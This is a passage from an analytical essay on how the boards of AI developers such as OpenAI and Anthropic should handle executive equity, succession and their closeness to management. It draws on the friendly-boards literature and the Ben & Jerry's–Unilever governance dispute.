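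An executive with 1.4% of the shares can expect to gain $84 million from the launch, and a director with 0.01% can expect $600,000. They may agree completely and sincerely, but neither has a financial reason to examine the $20 billion closely. If the company's purpose is to benefit humanity, their shares give them a common interest in acting against it.

Directors without shares avoid this problem, as Anthropic's trustees do. But such directors have less reason to work long hours or to notice that a chief executive is wasting money, which makes the idleness Karnofsky worries about more likely. A good cash fee is a reasonable compromise, since it pays for a director's time without rewarding a higher share price.

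Altman's position shows that a chief executive without equity can still have conflicts of interest. He told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the October 2025 restructuring did not give him any. Taylor confirmed in 2024 that the board had discussed whether giving him a stake would be good for the company and its mission. Without one, Altman gains little directly from a hurried launch. But his fortune is in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI, so the directors have to watch many small conflicts instead of one large one. Control can also tempt people who have no financial stake, as Musk showed when he tried to take over a nonprofit that had no shares to sell.

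Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, though the pledges are not legally binding. Even if the founders keep them, a higher share price would mean more money for causes they care about, much as it does for the OpenAI Foundation. The pledges weaken personal greed as a motive for launching early, but founders who believe their donations will save lives may want the money just as much.

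Equity also affects whom a company attracts. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei worried about whether such large rewards would make it harder to keep employees committed to the mission. If they do, a board that relies on staff to warn it about risks will gradually come to depend on people who joined for the shares.

A board can reduce these effects without abolishing equity pay. It can make executives hold their shares for years after they leave, so that they bear some of the cost of an accident they made more likely. It can also take back awards from an executive who concealed a safety problem. Nasdaq already requires listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on faulty accounts, and a board could do the same for bonuses based on faulty safety reports. Neither measure makes an executive bear the harm to outsiders, so the directors still have to weigh that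 harm.

### Choosing a successor before one is needed

In its prospectus, Anthropic called Dario and Daniela Amodei "critical to setting our strategic direction" and wrote that they would be "difficult to replace", according to Gerut. Companies often give investors such warnings, but if directors believe a chief executive would be hard to replace, they will hesitate to dismiss that person even when they have good reason to. Having a credible successor therefore strengthens a board, even if the successor is never needed.

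The succession plan should name someone who could take over immediately and someone who could be ready in a year or two. The directors should ask the emergency candidate every year whether they would serve after a resignation, an illness or a dismissal. OpenAI's directors could not ask Murati this in November 2023 without revealing what they intended. If they had asked every year, the question would have revealed nothing, and they might have learned in advance that she would not support a dismissal.

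A candidate can still change their mind, particularly if staff are threatening to leave. A director who has run a large company can cover that risk by agreeing to serve as interim chief executive for three months. The board would then have time to find a permanent successor, instead of having to do so over a weekend as OpenAI's did.

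## How much a board should share its executives' views

The main objection to close agreement between a board and its executives is that directors who always agree cannot check the executives. A board can write a mandate, appraise its chief executive and line up a successor, but these tools are useless if the directors never want to overrule anyone.

Suppose a developer's executives misjudge 10 of every 100 releases. Directors who read the same briefings and share the same assumptions will probably misjudge the same ten, so their approval adds nothing. Directors who reach their own view might catch six of the ten, even if their judgment is no better than the executives', because they make different mistakes. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two boards apart, since both would approve nearly everything.

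The objection is strongest when the board and executives agree on facts as well as goals. A director who wants exactly what the chief executive wants can still doubt a test result and ask to see the data, but has no reason to ask if they also take the chief executive's word for the result. A board can also have too little in common with its executives, because people confide less in someone who is likely to stop them.

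### Why a chief executive might keep quiet

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that shareholders sometimes do better with a board that is fairly friendly to management. In their economic model, a board monitors the chief executive by making some decisions in his place, and advises him on the rest. It does both better when it knows more about the company, and it depends on him for much of that knowledge. If he tells the directors about a project, they give him better advice but are also more likely to overrule him. An independent board overrules more readily, so he has more reason to withhold information from it.

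A chief executive may dislike interference from the board because he prefers a different project, enjoys being in charge, or will lose some of his subordinates' respect. Joseph Bower, whom Adams and Ferreira quote, thought formally outvoting a chief executive was "tantamount to firing" him.

In a simplified version of the model, A is the value to the chief executive of better advice, B is the harm to him from interference, and p is how much he raises the chance of interference by sharing what he knows. He shares if A is greater than p × B. With A = 3 and B = 10, he shares when p is 0.2, because the expected harm is 2. He stops once p reaches 0.3, because the expected harm then equals the benefit.

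The table compares two hypothetical boards. Each interferes three and a half times as often when it is informed as when it is not, but the tougher board interferes more often in both cases.

| | Friendlier board | Tougher board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of interference if he tells it nothing | 10% | 14% |
| Chance of interference if he tells it everything | 35% | 49% |
| Extra chance from sharing (p) | 0.25 | 0.35 |
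| Expected cost of sharing (p × 10) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| His choice when advice is worth 3 | Shares | Keeps quiet |
| Actual chance of interference | 35% | 14% |

The tougher board interferes less than half as often as the friendlier one, because it doesn't know enough to object. It also gives worse advice. Replacing the friendlier board with the tougher one would therefore weaken oversight, even if the company meant to strengthen it.

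### What the simple rule leaves out

In an earlier version of the paper, Adams and Ferreira (2005) derive a condition for sharing. In slightly simpler notation, it is M − V + p(V − b) ≥ 0, where M is the chief executive's uncertainty about the best project without advice, V is the uncertainty that remains after an informed board has advised him, and b is the value he puts on keeping control. Rearranging this gives M − V ≥ p(b − V), so A stands for M − V and B for b − V. B is smaller than b because, if the board takes over a decision, he would rather it were informed.

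The simple rule also treats p as fixed, but in the full model the directors choose how hard to monitor, and p equals I × V, where I is the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling the board's independence therefore doubles the extra interference that results from candour.

Directors who know that the chief executive prefers a different project have a reason to exaggerate their advice, and he has a reason to discount it. The advice he can believe becomes vaguer as their preferences move apart. If the best project lies somewhere between 0 and 1 and his preference differs from the board's by 0.05, the board can credibly tell him only which of three ranges it lies in. If the difference is 0.01, the board can tell him which of seven. Agreement on goals therefore improves the advice even if it has no effect on monitoring.

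In the model, shareholders choose a fully independent board if the chief executive cares little about control, and a friendlier one if he cares more. If he cares enormously, they again choose a fully independent board, because a board friendly enough to win his confidence would hardly monitor him at all. A founder who believes nobody else can be trusted with advanced AI may well be in that last group, in which case a friendly board would gain little.

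Shareholders will accept a chief executive who withholds information only if the board has a reasonable chance of learning what he knows without him. When he is almost the only source, they always choose a board friendly enough to get him to talk. The argument for a friendly board is therefore weaker at a company whose testers report directly to the board, because the board loses less if the chief executive says nothing. An AI developer can reduce its need for a friendly board by improving its reporting lines.

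The chief executive in the model either reveals what he knows or stays silent, but he never lies. The model therefore cannot cover the most serious complaint about Altman in 2023, that he had given directors inaccurate information. Adams and Ferreira also assume that the board cannot punish silence, since part-time directors may not know what to ask for. That assumption is weaker if executives must send the board every safety report, because the directors then know which document is missing.

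Companies in several European countries divide the jobs of advising and monitoring executives between a management board and a supervisory board. A chief executive there can ask for advice without giving the people who monitor him information they could use against him. Adams and Ferreira suggest that a single board can achieve some of this separation through a committee, such as an audit committee. This would suit a decision about prices better than one about a dangerous model. Suppose a chief executive tells his advisers about an alarming test result because he trusts them not to pass it on. He will get better advice, but the directors who could halt the release will not know about the result. On safety, it seems better to require executives to share such information with those directors, even at some loss of candour.

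### Evidence from ordinary companies

James Westphal tested the idea that friendly directors make poor monitors. For *Collaboration in the Boardroom* (1999), he surveyed 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors of large American companies about their friendships, how often the chief executive sought advice, and how closely the board monitored management. Chief executives with friends on the board sought and received more advice, and Westphal found no sign that friendship reduced monitoring. Companies whose chief executives received more advice tended to perform better afterwards. This supports part of Adams and Ferreira's argument, though directors have an obvious reason to overstate their own monitoring in a survey.

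In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen used company records to study roughly 1,500 large and medium-sized listed American companies between 1996 and 2010. They calculated the share of each board that had joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance. Their pay rose without a closer link to results, and their companies invested more.

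Coles and colleagues also found that the usual count of independent directors can be misleading. If eight of a board's ten directors are independent but six of those eight joined under the current chief executive, the board is 80% independent by the usual count. Only 20% of its directors are independent and joined before the chief executive took office. The second measure better explained how closely boards monitored executives.

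The two studies are compatible, because friendship and appointment are different ties. A director who joined the board before the chief executive took office may like him but owe him nothing, and one who joined later may feel indebted to him while barely knowing him. Westphal also measured how much directors reported doing, whereas Coles and colleagues measured what happened to chief executives when results were bad, which is more relevant to the objection.

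Agreement on strategy seems to help companies on average. *To Agree or Not to Agree?* (Kellermanns and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis, found that companies tended to perform better when their managers had a shared understanding of priorities, though individual studies had given mixed results. The studies mainly measured agreement among managers, who have to carry out a strategy together, so they are weaker evidence about directors, whose job includes questioning the strategy.

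Cause and effect are hard to separate in all of this evidence. Managers probably argue less when business is good, so success may produce agreement as well as result from it. A chief executive who has done well for ten years will have seen most of the board replaced, and the directors will have little reason to dismiss him after one bad year. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach make the general point that a board's membership affects what it does, but the company's circumstances affect both. They suggest reading many studies as joint evidence about how companies choose directors and what those directors then do. This may be why several large studies found no systematic relation between a board's independence and company performance in the decades before American rules began to require more independent directors in the early 2000s.

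### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

The studies measure companies mainly by profits, share prices and the treatment of chief executives. Harm that a model did to people outside the company would barely affect those measures unless customers left or someone sued. An average over hundreds of companies is also a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster. Friendly boards could produce slightly better results in 99 years out of 100 and still be the wrong choice if the hundredth year were bad enough.

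OpenAI's history fits the measure used by Coles and colleagues surprisingly well. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, all but Toner had joined the board before he became chief executive in 2019. When he returned, D'Angelo was the only director left from before his tenure. One company proves little, and Altman did not choose the new directors by himself, but the pattern is what their results would predict.

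The same measure does not work at Anthropic, because Dario Amodei has run the company since it began. Every outside director counts as joining under him, including those the trust chose. The trust's choices may owe him much less than an ordinary company's directors owe the chief executive who recruited them. How much less depends on how the trustees find candidates, and the public knows little about that.

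The reasoning behind the friendly-boards model probably applies to developers of advanced AI better than the statistics do, because it assumes only a chief executive who values control and knows more than the board. These developers have such chief executives, whose advantage in technical knowledge over part-time directors is unusually large. But unlike most companies, they already write formal reports on their riskiest decisions, so their boards can learn a good deal without relying on the chief executive's goodwill.

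### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Ben & Jerry's, the American ice-cream maker, shows what can happen when a board and executives share too few views. Unilever, a British consumer-goods group, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to keep a separate board to protect its social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the arrangement in detail.

The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, and the nine other directors chose their own colleagues and successors. Only a majority of the nine could ask for one of them to leave. The board was mainly responsible for the social mission and the "essential integrity" of the brand, and also directed the company's charitable giving. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive after consulting one or two directors, so the board could not replace the person every employee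 worked for.

This worked for about twenty years, at least in public. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept the factory open. Tensions were frequent, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but both sides settled their disputes in private.

The arrangement broke down over Israel. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired in 2022, because the directors thought that selling ice cream in the occupied territories conflicted with the company's values. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a sentence promising that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board then told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position. Israeli law did not let the licensee sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the territories,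 so it was difficult for the brand to leave the territories and stay in Israel.

Both sides could cite the founding documents. The board cited its responsibility for the social mission. Fried and Reiter answer that the agreed priorities concerned matters such as sustainability, charities and farming, and that the company's articles required the mission to be "nonpartisan". The two sides could not agree on what the documents covered, even though the documents listed eleven priorities, far more detail than any AI developer's mission contains.

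At least six American states decided to sell their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, but it had also just published disappointing results, so the boycott may explain only part of the fall. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names, so the directors could no longer stop the sales they had tried to end.

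The board of Ben & Jerry's sued the company's owner, Unilever, settled in December 2022, and sued again in November 2024. The settlement let the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, choose which human rights groups received $5 million from Unilever, subject to Unilever's consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. When Mittal chose two groups that supported a boycott of Israel, Unilever refused, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. Fortune (2026) reported that the board also accused Unilever of forcing out a chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism. Unilever maintained that he had resigned voluntarily. If the board was right, it finally had a chief executive who agreed with it until Unilever removed him.

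Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum then introduced a new code of conduct and term limits that counted the years directors had already served. Six of the eight members of Ben & Jerry's board left, including Mittal, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Because Magnum changed the rules on who could serve, it did not need the right to remove directors. The directors dispute that Magnum was allowed to change those rules.

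*Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that on 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. The judge read the merger agreement as giving the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments in their own names. The directors' right to enforce the agreement in court turned out to be narrow, although the agreement had seemed to give the board strong protection for more than twenty years.

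Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their experience in areas such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), co-founder Ben Cohen said that the company had added them improperly and that its owner was undermining the mission's independence. A spokesperson for Ben & Jerry's replied that the appointments complied with the merger agreement.

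On 4 September Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of abusive conduct, appointing friends to the board and directing about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers called the filing part of a campaign of intimidation over her advocacy for Palestinian rights. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, they illustrate the danger of letting a board choose its own members.

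Ben & Jerry's' *Act Now to Protect Students* (September 2026) asked customers to support a campaign to keep federal immigration agents away from schools. That counts against Cohen's earlier charge, reported in The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026), that Magnum was ruining the brand by stopping it from criticising President Trump. But the dispute was always about who could choose the causes, and an owner can allow many campaigns while vetoing the ones that would harm it most.

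### The argument over mission directors

Fried and Reiter use this history to argue against "self-appointed mission guardians" who can override investors. They know of only three companies that raised money from profit-seeking investors while giving such guardians power to protect a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk also answer to bodies with a charitable purpose, but Fried and Reiter think those purposes align closely with the investors' interests. Patagonia and Bosch have no outside investors to override.

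Investors cannot replace guardians who perform badly. Rewarding guardians for good work is also difficult for a company, because "benefiting society" has no agreed measure. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians may cause "double trouble" by harming investors and defeating their own mission. They count OpenAI's 2023 crisis as an example, because the directors endangered the investors' money and some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors.

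Two of the three companies studied had a public breakdown, but three is a very small sample. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, as the paper discloses. The Ben & Jerry's case can support the opposite lesson. The directors failed because Unilever controlled the chief executive and could transfer the Israeli business without them, so more power might have served their mission better, at greater cost to investors.

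The comparison with OpenAI has a different weakness. Fried and Reiter think the directors dismissed the chief executive at least partly because the safety mission seemed to demand it, but WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. Any board should dismiss a chief executive it does not believe, so the failure of OpenAI's board is better evidence about secrecy and bad preparation than about directors committed to a mission.

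Fried and Reiter do not think that guardians always fail. They note that the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted two decades. They also accept that the stakes are higher with AI, which could threaten humanity, and say they do not know whether the guardians at OpenAI make society better off. Their main doubt about the social benefit is that a careful company may leave the profitable opportunities to careless ones.

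The case for mission directors depends heavily on how often a rival would cause the same accident they prevented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these directors block ten releases at a cost of $5 billion each, and only one of the ten would have caused an accident, with $200 billion in damage. They were wrong nine times out of ten, but they saved $200 billion at a cost of $50 billion. If there is a 50% chance that a rival would have caused the same accident anyway, they saved $100 billion on average, which is still worth the cost. They do more harm than good only if that chance is above 75%. At an ice-cream company, no single mistake is likely to be large enough to justify so many false alarms.

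Mission directors also have a duty to consider people outside the company, who would bear most of the harm from an accident. Governments could make companies pay for that harm or forbid the riskiest releases. According to an essay in ProMarket (2024), government must almost certainly play a crucial role, and the developers' unusual structures are tentative private answers to the same problem. Until regulators can judge a new model as quickly as a company can release it, a director with no shares may be one of the few people able to object in time.

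Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, worries more that such directors will do too little. In a 2023 article that Fried and Reiter cite, he wrote that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much cash. He had argued with Lucian Bebchuk in 2020 that directors of ordinary companies put shareholders first because investors appoint them and often pay them in shares. Anthropic's trustees have neither incentive, but they still oversee a company that has to raise money. In November 2026, he and Frazier (2026) discussed the company's prospectus in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, including what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

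*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss 2026) uses "aligned structuring" for legal arrangements such as OpenAI's former nonprofit control and capped profits. Drawing on Weiss, Fried and Reiter describe several ways to get around these arrangements without needing a vote on the board. Venture capitalists can release their money in stages and press for less spending on safety before each payment. Technology companies can apply the same pressure through a partnership, and an irreplaceable founder can refuse to cooperate.

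Fried's and Tallarita's worries could both apply to the same board. The board might give in to executives on dozens of small decisions because the company always needs money, then lose confidence in them and suddenly try to stop them. This combination describes OpenAI in 2023 better than either worry alone. Smaller, more frequent disagreements would help with both problems, because directors would get practice at refusing and executives would learn that a refusal is not an attempt to remove them.

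Fried and Reiter recommend that investors keep a "kill switch", the power to dismiss the guardians by a large majority. In May 2026 they wrote that Anthropic had one, but by October the company's charter no longer contained it. A kill switch would limit the damage from a reckless board, but every mission director would also learn from it how far investors will let them go. A trustee who expects to be dismissed for blocking a $100 billion product may approve it and object to something smaller instead.

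### Whether structure changes conduct

In a comparison of developers' missions published in November 2026, Lévesque examines whether the unusual structures affect what the companies do. The three developers have different legal forms, and OpenAI has changed its own twice, so the comparison covers differences between companies and changes within one.

Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, finds that the three AI companies still converge on commercial goals, and concludes that corporate structure alone does not make AI companies live up to their missions. Financial pressure weakens these structures, and preparing to sell shares to the public adds to that pressure. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company operating at a loss cannot ignore the people who might finance it.

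The finding is a useful corrective to the companies' claims, but similar conduct does not prove that structure has no effect. The developers compete for the same customers and researchers, which would push them towards similar behaviour whatever their boards wanted. A board with strong powers might also change only one decision in several years, and outsiders might never hear about it. Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced eleven days after Lévesque's report, is weak evidence either way because the board's part in it is unknown.

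Stronger evidence would be a case in which a board gave up a large amount of revenue over its executives' objections. No such case is publicly known at a leading developer, which supports Lévesque. But executives may never propose a risky release if they expect the board to refuse it, and a board that works well in this way would leave little evidence. Minutes and withdrawn proposals could distinguish it from a board that approves everything, but the companies do not publish them.

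Lévesque expects a stock-market listing to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but also to give critics new ways to act. Listed companies have to disclose more, and their shareholders can campaign or sue. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, but they could sue if the company misled them about its safety checks. Unilever's investors brought a similar case, claiming that the company had hidden the risks of its quarrel with Ben & Jerry's board. The court dismissed it because the investors had not shown that Unilever meant to deceive them.
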